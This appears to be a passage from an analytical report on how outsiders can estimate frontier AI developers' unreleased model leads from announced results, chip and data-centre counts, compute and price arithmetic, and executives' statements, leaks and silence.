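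### Why announced results are a biased sample

A developer decides which problems to try, which successes to publish and when. The August announcement called its ten proofs "a selection" and did not give the number of attempts. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but added that it had not spent much on each one. The failures therefore don't set an upper bound on the model's ability, since it might have solved some of these problems with more computation.

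The selection can begin before the model does any work. OpenAI said the Erdős disproof in May came from testing a model on a collection of Erdős problems. Erdős left hundreds of problems, and some probably remained unsolved because few people had tried hard to solve them. A success on one of them is real, but an analyst needs to know how many problems the model was tested on to judge how good it is.

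A contest with problems chosen by outsiders removes most of this bias. In February 2026 OpenAI entered First Proof, for which leading mathematicians had set ten research problems they had already solved in private. OpenAI (2026) judged that at least five of its model's attempts were probably correct. This was less spectacular than solving a Millennium Prize problem but more useful for measurement, because everyone could see that up to half the attempts had failed. The Olympiad has the same advantage. In 2025 both companies missed the same problem and had to count it in their scores.

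In October, OpenAI reported its results more fully by including statistics on the number of problems attempted. An analyst can use those counts to estimate a success rate. The rate depends on how the company chose the problems, so it does not measure how the model would do on a random open question.

Rivals also affect the timing. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September after hearing that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The rumour was wrong. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had instead solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. According to Willison, they had worked on it for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, mainly running the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival that credited the work to a secret Anthropic model would have been mistaken, because two experts had done it with commercially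 available tools.

The date of a result can therefore reflect when someone decided to try the problem. OpenAI's new model may have been able to solve Navier–Stokes a little earlier, and without the rumour the company might have tried much later. A cluster of announcements could result from a sudden jump in ability, or from several companies deciding in the same month to spend millions of dollars on famous problems.

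A lead may also be confined to mathematics, where a developer can train on an unlimited supply of checkable problems, then run thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. OpenAI stressed that its Erdős disproof came from a general-purpose model with no special system for searching through proofs. This makes a lead beyond mathematics more plausible than Google DeepMind's specially prepared Olympiad system did. But a general-purpose model can still be much better at proofs than at managing a long project, and outsiders can't tell from announced theorems whether it is.

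To judge whether a lead is general, an analyst can look for results from the same model in several fields. On 1 December, CBS News' *Anthropic says unreleased Claude models found theoretical way to crack internet encryption* (2026) reported a new method for attacking mathematical problems used in encryption. This widens the evidence only slightly, because cryptography rests on much of the same mathematics. A verified result in biology or engineering would be stronger evidence of a general lead. So would a higher general capability score, which some developers now publish for their internal models.

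## Chips, data centres and training compute

Large data centres are visible to satellites even when a developer keeps its results private. Analysts use photographs, permits and financial records to estimate how many chips a company has. From that, they try to estimate how large a model the company could have trained and how good that model might be.

### From chips to capability

A company owns or rents a stock of chips and gives some of them to one training run. The run's total compute is:

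training compute = chips in the run × peak speed × utilisation × duration

Peak speed is the number of operations per second listed on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Suppose a company gives a run 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and the run achieves 40% of that:

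50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

An outsider seldom knows any of these inputs exactly. The ranges below are invented but modest.

| Input | Low | Example | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the run | 35,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |
| Peak speed (operations per second) | 10^15 | 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Duration | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^26 |

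The highest total is 13 times the lowest. If the four errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and a more realistic range is about 1 to 4 × 10^26. Even that range starts at about the 10^26 threshold in the Californian and New York laws, so the analyst couldn't be sure the model had crossed it.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit format, and twice as many in FP8, a less precise 8-bit format. An operation counts as one FLOP in either format.

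The final step, from FLOP to capability, depends on the company's data and methods, and outsiders can't photograph the methods as they can the chips. If new methods make each operation three times as effective, a run of 10^26 FLOP produces as good a model as 3 × 10^26 FLOP did before.

### Counting chips from outside

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public effort to track AI data centres. Its *Methodology* describes how researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and earlier research, then buy satellite images of them. An AI data centre looks different from a warehouse because it has large cooling units on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

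The cooling units are the most useful of these, because the electricity that chips use becomes heat that the building must remove. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, puts their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave the building's water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which implies almost the same capacity. Companies also generally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application often gives the number of generators and the power of each.

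The next step is to estimate how many chips the power can run. Epoch AI's figures imply that an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. The 50,000 chips in the example would therefore need 73 megawatts. A site with 100 megawatts could run 69,000 H100s, or 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which have the computing capacity of 121,000 H100s. Even with a perfect power estimate, an analyst who assumes a site has GB200s when it has H100s would overestimate its computing capacity by about 75%. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers the type from what the owner was probably buying about three months earlier.

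Epoch AI expresses the results in *H100 equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. It estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. It has also made larger mistakes, such as first putting Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres are even harder to assess because they can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside.

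As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Finding a site doesn't reveal who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the Omaha site at 199,000 H100 equivalents, but lists Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user. Google could be using those chips for its frontier models, other products or cloud customers.

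### Which developers have the chips

Analysts need business records to work out which developers use which data centres. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its total computing power over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 2025 figure into 1.74 million H100 equivalents, using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year.

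OpenAI's reported cloud spending provides a check on the estimate based on power. The company spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100 equivalents at the rental prices of the time. The two methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 384,000 based on power and 506,000 based on spending.

The main evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Epoch AI uses the figure but allows for a larger error because OpenAI may have been biased. Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Both numbers could be right if Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year or if its chips were cheaper, and it does rent many Trainium chips from Amazon and TPUs from Google. Satellite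 work supports an estimate that Anthropic had more than a million H100 equivalents. The Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equal to 470,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers in December 2025.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
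| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more computing power. Google's and Meta's figures are especially uncertain because outsiders don't know how much of each company's computing power goes to its AI laboratory.

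Chip makers' accounts help outsiders estimate total chip supply but seldom show who uses the chips. Nvidia's annual filing mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers. This is almost certainly OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Google uses some TPUs itself and rents out others, including to Anthropic.

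These estimates also go out of date quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. An analyst who used the December 2025 table a year later could therefore underestimate both companies several-fold, and could easily rank them in the wrong order.

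### How developers divide their compute

AI developers use most of their chips to serve customers and run experiments, rather than to train the next flagship model. Most of these experiments never become products. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

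Anthropic spent a larger share on research. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of the company's finances that it spent $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on serving customers, a split of roughly 60 to 40. The figure for serving customers is less certain because it comes from applying a reported profit margin to the company's revenue.

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its research compute for the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and AI-led research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Both are shares of research compute only, so they don't show how much compute went to customers or to any one training run. A rival could infer that AI agents were already using a noticeable share of Anthropic's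 research compute, but that week may not have been typical.

Anthropic wants developers to report such numbers because it considers computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can count chips and inspect the records of what they ran. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check.

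Dean and Larsen use an invented example to show what rivals would learn. In it, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its compute to make its models more capable, while one that has agreed to slow down uses 20%. The hard part is deciding what to count, since safety research can also improve a model and customers' conversations can become training data. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against companies determined to cheat, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

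### Estimating a model's size from its price

Analysts can also estimate a model's size from its price, without using chip data. A model's *active parameters* are the ones it uses for each token, and the more it has, the more each token costs to produce. If analysts can guess that cost from the price, they can roughly estimate the number of active parameters.

Suppose a company charges $5 for a million tokens and keeps 60% of that as gross margin. Producing them costs $2, which pays for one hour on a chip that costs $2 an hour. At 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, the chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in that hour, or 1.44 × 10^12 per token. A model needs about two operations per active parameter to produce a token, so this one has about 720 billion active parameters.

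The estimate depends heavily on guesses about margin and utilisation. If the margin is 80%, the same price implies 360 billion active parameters. If only utilisation changes, from 40% to 30%, it implies 540 billion. The company may also have based the price on what customers will pay, with little regard to cost.

Serving speed also limits how many active parameters a model can have, because chips have to read them from memory to write a token. If a group of chips can read 20 trillion bytes a second and one user receives 40 tokens a second, the chips can read at most 500 billion bytes per token. At one byte per parameter, the model has no more than 500 billion active parameters. But an outsider has to guess how many chips are in the group. Some services also let a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together, which makes the large model look smaller than it is.

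Size then leads to training compute. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text, so with *N* active parameters and *r* training tokens per parameter:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × (*r* × *N*) = 6*rN*²

Because *N* is squared, an analyst who overestimates a model's size by a factor of two will overestimate its training compute by a factor of four.

### The estimate for Claude Opus 4

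Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, used both approaches on Anthropic's Opus 4 series. Nesov guessed that Anthropic initially trained these models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8, using the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. This is close to the 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in the worked example above for the faster number format.

On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish adding that some took much less and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. Kaplan made the same disclosure in the article that published Anthropic's loss curve. The total includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get a low number by leaving out the later stages of training.

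Nesov published a revision the next day, replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*. Nesov supposes that the Opus 4 models took about a quarter of the original figure and works out what else must change.

| Assumption | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 |
| Chips, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60–70% | About 40% |
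| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | About 0.75 × 10^26 FLOP |

Nesov had assumed FP8 partly because Nvidia's Rubin chips run it 4.4 times as fast as BF16, instead of the usual two times. This suggested that Nvidia expected developers to train in FP8. If Anthropic used BF16, each chip did half as many operations per second as it would have in FP8. With half as many chips as well, the total compute would be a quarter as large.

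The other changes keep the estimate consistent with what Anthropic charges. At a given price and profit margin, lower utilisation means that each token takes more chip time, so the model must be smaller. Cutting utilisation from 60% to 40% reduces the implied size by a third, from 650 billion active parameters to about 430 billion, close to Nesov's new figure. Nesov also now assumes that training on 60 tokens per active parameter, rather than 120, makes the best use of compute for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time. With these values, 6*rN*² falls from 3.0 × 10^26 to 0.73 × 10^26.

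The revision is plausible, but the disclosure doesn't confirm it, because Anthropic gave only one upper limit and Nesov could adjust several assumptions to fit it. According to the reply, a model half the original size would also fit if utilisation were about 30%. That version keeps 120 tokens per parameter and gives the same training compute with a different model. Outsiders can now estimate the total training compute better, but they have little more certainty about the model size and utilisation behind it.

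Chip counts could not have revealed the mistake either, because both the original and the revised estimate imply a believable share of Anthropic's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, a few months before the first Opus 4 model came out. A training run of the size originally estimated would have used 24% of them, and one of the revised size 12%.

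### Models the disclosure may not cover

"Most" allows exceptions, which may be the models that matter most to a rival. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. On this reading, the models below that threshold are probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so a statement about 2026 doesn't strictly cover it. Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models also count towards "most".

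McCandlish said that some of the models under 10^26 had advanced the frontier. Opus 4.6 could be one of them, since it held the record on Anthropic's internal index in February. The disclosure therefore doesn't show that Anthropic trained its strongest models of late 2026 with so little compute, and it covers only released models.

Compute is also getting harder to attribute to a single model. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI both continue pretraining an already pretrained model and release several products along the way. Opus 5 may be an earlier checkpoint of the model that became Opus 5.5, and may have used less compute than the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the outputs of the larger Mythos 5. If so, a count of the compute used to train Opus 4.8 would miss much of the compute behind it, which went into Mythos 5.

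Analysts shouldn't divide every company's estimate by four. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic can't see their figures. An estimate for OpenAI could therefore be about right even if the same method gave too high a figure for Claude.

### What compute still reveals

The number of chips a developer has limits how much compute it could have used to train a secret model. A company with only 1,000 H100s would need more than 12 years for the 90-day run in the first example, so a rival can safely rule out a secret model of that size. For the largest developers, the limit is too high to rule out much. If Anthropic had used every chip it had in December 2025 for one 90-day FP8 run at 40% utilisation, it would have reached about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of its 2026 models used less than one-seventieth of that.

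Companies also use the computing capacity that training a model leaves free, so compute is a better guide to a company's research than to any one model. Kaplan thinks compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. Small experiments can't always replace large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that some improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A company with more chips can test such ideas at the scale where they work, while rivals with fewer chips may not discover them at all.

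Compute no longer gives a good estimate of how capable an unreleased model is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, the fourfold error in Nesov's first estimate is equivalent to about nine months of progress in methods. That is longer than almost every release lag on record, so an estimate of a hidden margin of a few months would be mostly noise.

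The rate of improvement is in dispute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little less than twofold a year. The difference from the sixfold rate may come partly from scale, since their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than 10^26. Patel and Han also couldn't include reinforcement learning or any company's private data, which a rival would most like to know about.

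机器之心 reports that Kaplan draws the stronger conclusion that a developer that put no limits on its research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single run. For this reason, Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that regulators should lower their threshold to 10^25 FLOP. In the LessWrong thread, backslashN worried that the disclosure undermines plans for an international slowdown that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, because smaller, unmonitored groups may be enough to train dangerous models.

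Nesov replies that scale still matters when methods improve. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods available later in 2026 are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 takes more. Anthropic can also apply the new methods to a larger run. Nesov expects the pretraining that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, that would occupy about 480,000 H100s, two-fifths of the company's estimated stock at the end of 2025. Outsiders would be more likely to spot preparations for a run that large than they were for Opus 4, whose training may have needed only 25,000 H100s.

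## What staff and executives say

Chip counts put only an upper limit on what a company could have trained. Its staff know which models it actually trained, and they talk about them in interviews, on social media, to investors and, anonymously, to reporters.

The most useful statements give a date and compare a model with something outsiders can test, so people can check them later. Claims in a share prospectus are often less exact, but investors can sue if they are false. Reporters check anonymous accounts before publishing them, though readers can't tell how much each source knows. A hint that something big is coming fits almost any outcome. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because a company may have reasons to keep quiet whether it has a great model or nothing.

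### Why free statements carry little weight

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and listeners can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that listeners can still learn from cheap talk, but that they learn less as their interests diverge from the speaker's. The speaker reveals only the broad range in which the truth lies.

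Suppose a rival thinks that a developer's hidden margin could be anything from 0 to 12 months, with every value equally likely. The developer wants the rival's estimate to be one month too high, perhaps to look strong without frightening the rival into a race. The rival wouldn't believe an exact figure, because the developer would inflate it. The most the developer can credibly say is that its margin is "small", meaning under 4 months, or "large", meaning over 4. The rival then estimates 2 months for "small" or 8 for "large". The dividing line is 4 months because a developer with exactly that margin wants the rival to believe 5, which is equally far from both estimates.

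If the developer wants the rival's estimate to be *b* months too high, the line is at 6 − 2*b* months. At *b* = 3 the line reaches zero, and the rival learns nothing from what the developer says. A company trying to impress investors usually wants their estimate to be as high as possible, so statements it risks nothing by making should hardly affect that estimate.

Most real statements carry some penalty if they are false, such as a fine or a damaged reputation. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a speaker whose penalty rises increasingly fast with the size of the lie. In the model, almost every speaker exaggerates, though less when the penalty is higher. Listeners allow for this, so they would underestimate a speaker who told the truth. They can still work out the true position of speakers with little to boast about, but speakers near the top all make the same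 very high claims. An AI company that says it is "far ahead" could therefore have a six-month lead or a twelve-month one.

False claims in a share prospectus carry a high penalty, since investors in the United States can sue over false or misleading statements of important facts. An exact claim about an internal model would therefore deserve more trust in a prospectus than on a podcast. But American courts often treat vague boasts, such as "industry-leading", as sales talk. Kartik also extends the model to let speakers be vague or stay silent without penalty. Legal liability thus makes exact claims more reliable but gives companies a reason to make fewer of them.

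### Statements that outsiders could later test

In mid-2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models in the company's labs were "not that far ahead from what the public has access to for free". Willison posted the quotation on 9 July. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* took her remark to mean that no major leap was imminent. At the time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, were promising major advances. Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, accused OpenAI of bluffing.

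OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, two months later. In the Redwood Research post that dates GPT-4's pretraining, Buck and Anders describe o1 as much better than earlier models in some areas. They trace it to a project called Q*, which existed by November 2023, and conclude that OpenAI kept it secret for ten months. So OpenAI had been working on it for at least seven months when Murati spoke.

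Murati may still have been telling the truth. Q* may have been an early research project in the summer, and she put no number on "not that far." The public was only about two months behind, though the gap in reasoning was large. An analyst who treated the remark as a forecast would have missed the start of the faster progress that Epoch AI dates to September 2024.

In an interview recorded a couple of days after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Mark Chen of OpenAI said that the company already had internal models as good as Gemini 3 and would release them soon. The podcast, Core Memory's *OpenAI's Research Chief On The Soup Wars, Poker And The Next Models* (2025), came out on 1 December, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later.

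According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, GPT-5.2 scored 73 on an index of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching Gemini 3 Pro and beating GPT-5.1's 70. Chen's claim held up, although outsiders don't know whether GPT-5.2 was the model Chen meant. GPT-5.2 also used a new, higher reasoning setting, so extra computation may explain some of its three-point gain over GPT-5.1.

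OpenAI's executives told reporters that test customers had used GPT-5.2 for "several weeks". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, points out that OpenAI must then have finished the model before Altman declared a "code red" in response to Gemini 3. OpenAI had a motive to say this, since it wanted to show that it hadn't rushed the release. But it also named some of the testers, including Notion, Shopify and Zoom, and the statement is more credible because any of them could have contradicted it.

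When a company calls a model its "most capable", it usually means among the models it offers. On 4 September 2026, TechCentral's *OpenAI chases Anthropic's enterprise lead with GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI had described Astra as its most capable model yet, but the stronger model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was already in training. An analyst who took the phrase literally would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had no stronger unreleased model.

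### Astra as a private advantage

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, posted on 5 September 2026 that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn’t generally available". Sottiaux added that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had moved some plans forward by six months, and would launch them at DevDay, its developer conference, instead of in mid-2027. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reproduces the post. OpenAI had begun rolling out Astra two days before the post (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*).

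The post is unusually good evidence that an unreleased model can help its owner, because Sottiaux was in a position to know, gave a figure and signed the statement. But the six months refer to a product schedule, so they don't show that Astra was six months ahead of public models.

The figure doesn't measure overall speed either. A team that got Astra with eleven months of work left on a project and finished it in five would have worked 2.2 times as fast on that project. Other projects may have gained much less, since Sottiaux said only that "some" plans had moved. The team might also have added staff or dropped features. Liberty suggests that a company's advantage depends on the model's quality multiplied by how well the organisation uses it, so part of the gain could have come from better ways of working with AI agents.

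Sottiaux didn't say when staff had first used Astra, but OpenAI had published mathematical results from an internal version in early August, so the private advantage lasted at least a month. Outsiders can check what OpenAI launches at DevDay, but they can't confirm that the schedule changed without seeing the old one.

The post's timing is another reason for caution. Astra had just gone on sale, and a story about how much it had helped OpenAI's own staff was good advertising. But rivals also learned from the post that they had been at a disadvantage, and regulators gained a reason to take an interest in internal use. Sottiaux's claim that Astra helped is therefore more believable than the exact size of the gain.

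Sottiaux wrote about the advantage in the past tense, but the Navier–Stokes model produced its proof on the same day. Some people at OpenAI were already using Astra's successor, though it's unclear from the post whether the Codex team was.

### Hints with nothing to check

In December 2024 Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI employee, wrote on X that "we have already achieved AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Al-Sibai notes in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"* that Kazemi didn't mean AI that was better than any human at any task. Kazemi added that this was even clearer with o1, which OpenAI had just fully released. The post is therefore better evidence of how Kazemi defined AGI than of any hidden model.

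Rumours of a secret breakthrough at OpenAI spread the next month. Fortune (2025) traces them partly to a post by the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that reasoning models could produce data for training stronger ones. The better model OpenAI had in-house was o3, which it had already announced, and Altman asked fans to lower their expectations. By July 2026 Altman was saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). Neither of Altman's remarks includes a date or a score that an analyst could use.

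Another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, promised a "much better version" of the company's Olympiad model within months. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reports that the system was still in development and that OpenAI was preparing it for wider release. This helps show how far along the model was, but "much better" is vague, and Tworek gave no test for judging it.

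Staff may also describe impressive work without naming the model that did it. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude spend more than two weeks rewriting one of the company's apps. He estimated that the work used thousands of agents, perhaps tens of thousands. Liberty first assumed that the agents ran on Mythos or Fable, but then wondered whether Cherny had used an unreleased model. Analysts can't count such a result towards a hidden margin unless they can identify the model.

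Rumours that Google has a far better model in-house are even less useful. They usually include no model name, date or test, and believers can take a strong release as vindication or the lack of one as a sign that Google is holding the model back. Liberty more modestly says that Google, Meta and others may have "some pretty good unreleased internal models". This is probably true of every large developer, so it doesn't help an analyst rank them. A rumour would be worth recording if it were more specific, for instance that Google's staff had a model in October that solved 60% of a named benchmark, compared with 40% for the best public model.

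### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Mills reported in Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful than what they've already released publicly". The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. According to Mills, the internal models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, but recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers.

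Both companies replied without commenting on the size of the gap. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and pointed to its pretraining delay. Neither company denied having much stronger models, but this is only weak confirmation because companies often avoid discussing unreleased products.

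The accounts contain no benchmark scores and no estimate of the gap in months. It is unclear which public model the sources had in mind, and a gap with Astra would mean something different from a gap with an older product. It is also unclear whether the two companies' gaps were similar, or how much the models cost to run. Mills describes the sources as familiar with the debates, but they may not have used the models, and some worked outside the companies.

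The twenty-four sources are weaker evidence than they appear, because many may be repeating the same information. If each person is twice as likely to describe a large gap when one exists as when none does, twenty-four independent sources would multiply the odds of a large gap by 2^24, or about 17 million. But if everyone at each of the two companies was repeating the same internal test result, there are only two independent pieces of evidence, and the odds rise fourfold. The actual increase is probably somewhere in between, since some sources may have seen different models or tests.

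Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee has more than half of the extra information that a company's chief executive has over an outside researcher. They think joining a frontier company would be about as informative for someone working on AI safety as seeing everything semi-public from 2.5 months in the future. That estimate covers safety methods as well as capabilities, so it does not measure the hidden margin. Rumours also travel between companies. Buck often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another, so an apparently independent source may be repeating a competitor's guess.

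The sources' motives affect how much weight their accounts deserve. People who fear a model's release have more reason to contact a reporter, and stressing the model's power helps their case. But employees who leak also risk their jobs, so their accounts deserve more weight than an anonymous post on social media.

Ten days later, Anthropic published figures that outsiders could compare with the phrase "far more powerful". Its unreleased model from September was 2.4 AECI points ahead of the best public Claude, or about a month of progress at the rate METR had estimated. The November model may have been further ahead, and a general index can miss a large lead in one field. The Axios report is good evidence that both companies had stronger models in-house, but it doesn't establish whether the margin was two months or eight.

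### What silence means

According to the *unravelling argument*, listeners should treat silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Milgrom's 2008 article *What the Seller Won't Tell You* applies the argument to sellers who can give buyers verifiable information.

Suppose five companies have hidden margins of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and each wants investors to think its margin is large. If no company discloses its margin, investors assume the average, 6 months, so the companies with 9 and 12 months gain by proving theirs. Investors then assume that a silent company has 3 months, the average of 0, 3 and 6, so the company with 6 proves its margin too. The company with 3 then does the same, and investors can conclude that the last silent company has a margin of 0.

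The argument assumes that a company loses nothing by publishing proof, but proof can reveal valuable secrets to rivals. Suppose publishing is worthwhile only if it raises investors' estimate of the company's margin by more than 5 months. The company with a 12-month margin still publishes, because investors would otherwise assume 6 months. The other four average 4.5 months, so the company with 9 months would raise the estimate by only 4.5 months and stays silent. A silent company could therefore have any margin from 0 to 9 months.

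Freedman, a researcher, recalls that OpenAI ran a small programme giving outsiders access to GPT-4 before its release. Participants had to sign an agreement not to reveal that the programme existed, so nobody could judge the model's quality from their silence. GPT-4 turned out to be very strong.

Evidence also has to be convincing, and developers can usually offer only part of it. An outside evaluator can confirm a benchmark score, but the developer may redact the evidence. A correct mathematical proof doesn't establish that a model is good at anything else.

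The unravelling argument also assumes that speakers want every listener to think highly of them. But a developer may want investors to believe its model is strong and regulators to believe it is manageable. Evidence of strength can lead to stricter rules or encourage rivals to try the same thing. Even an unproven claim can prompt a rival to start work, as the false rumour behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort did.

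To infer anything from an employee's silence, listeners must also know that the company has something to disclose. A developer between training runs may have no new model, and many employees may not know about a model that does exist. An employee might therefore stay silent because of ignorance, loyalty or a contract.

Silence is even harder to interpret when several people could speak. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that when disclosing verifiable information hurts the person who discloses it, disclosure by one party can reduce another's incentive to disclose. An employee who might lose a job by speaking may wait for a colleague to do it. In the paper's model, when concealing information hurts the person who conceals it instead, one party's disclosure can encourage another's. Strong reporting duties might therefore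 bring out more information than adding potential whistleblowers would.

Silence is probably stronger evidence of weakness when a company seems to be behind and needs money or customers. Such a company has much to gain by showing a strong model, as OpenAI did after Gemini 3, while a leader may have less to gain. Buck and Anders expect the leading company to become more secretive if AI speeds up its research, because it will feel less pressure to release models. Reading a leader's silence as weakness could then be a serious mistake.

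### Reasons to exaggerate and to understate

The same company may have opposite incentives with different audiences.

| Audience | Reason to exaggerate | Reason to understate |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | A larger lead can raise the company's value | False claims can lead to lawsuits |
| Recruits | Researchers want to use the best models | Secret projects are easier to protect if fewer people know of them |
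| Customers | A promised model may stop them from switching | They may put off buying the current one |
| Rivals | They may give up or agree to a joint slowdown | They may copy the work or speed up |
| Regulators | A powerful model can support a call for new rules | It can also bring rules the company dislikes |

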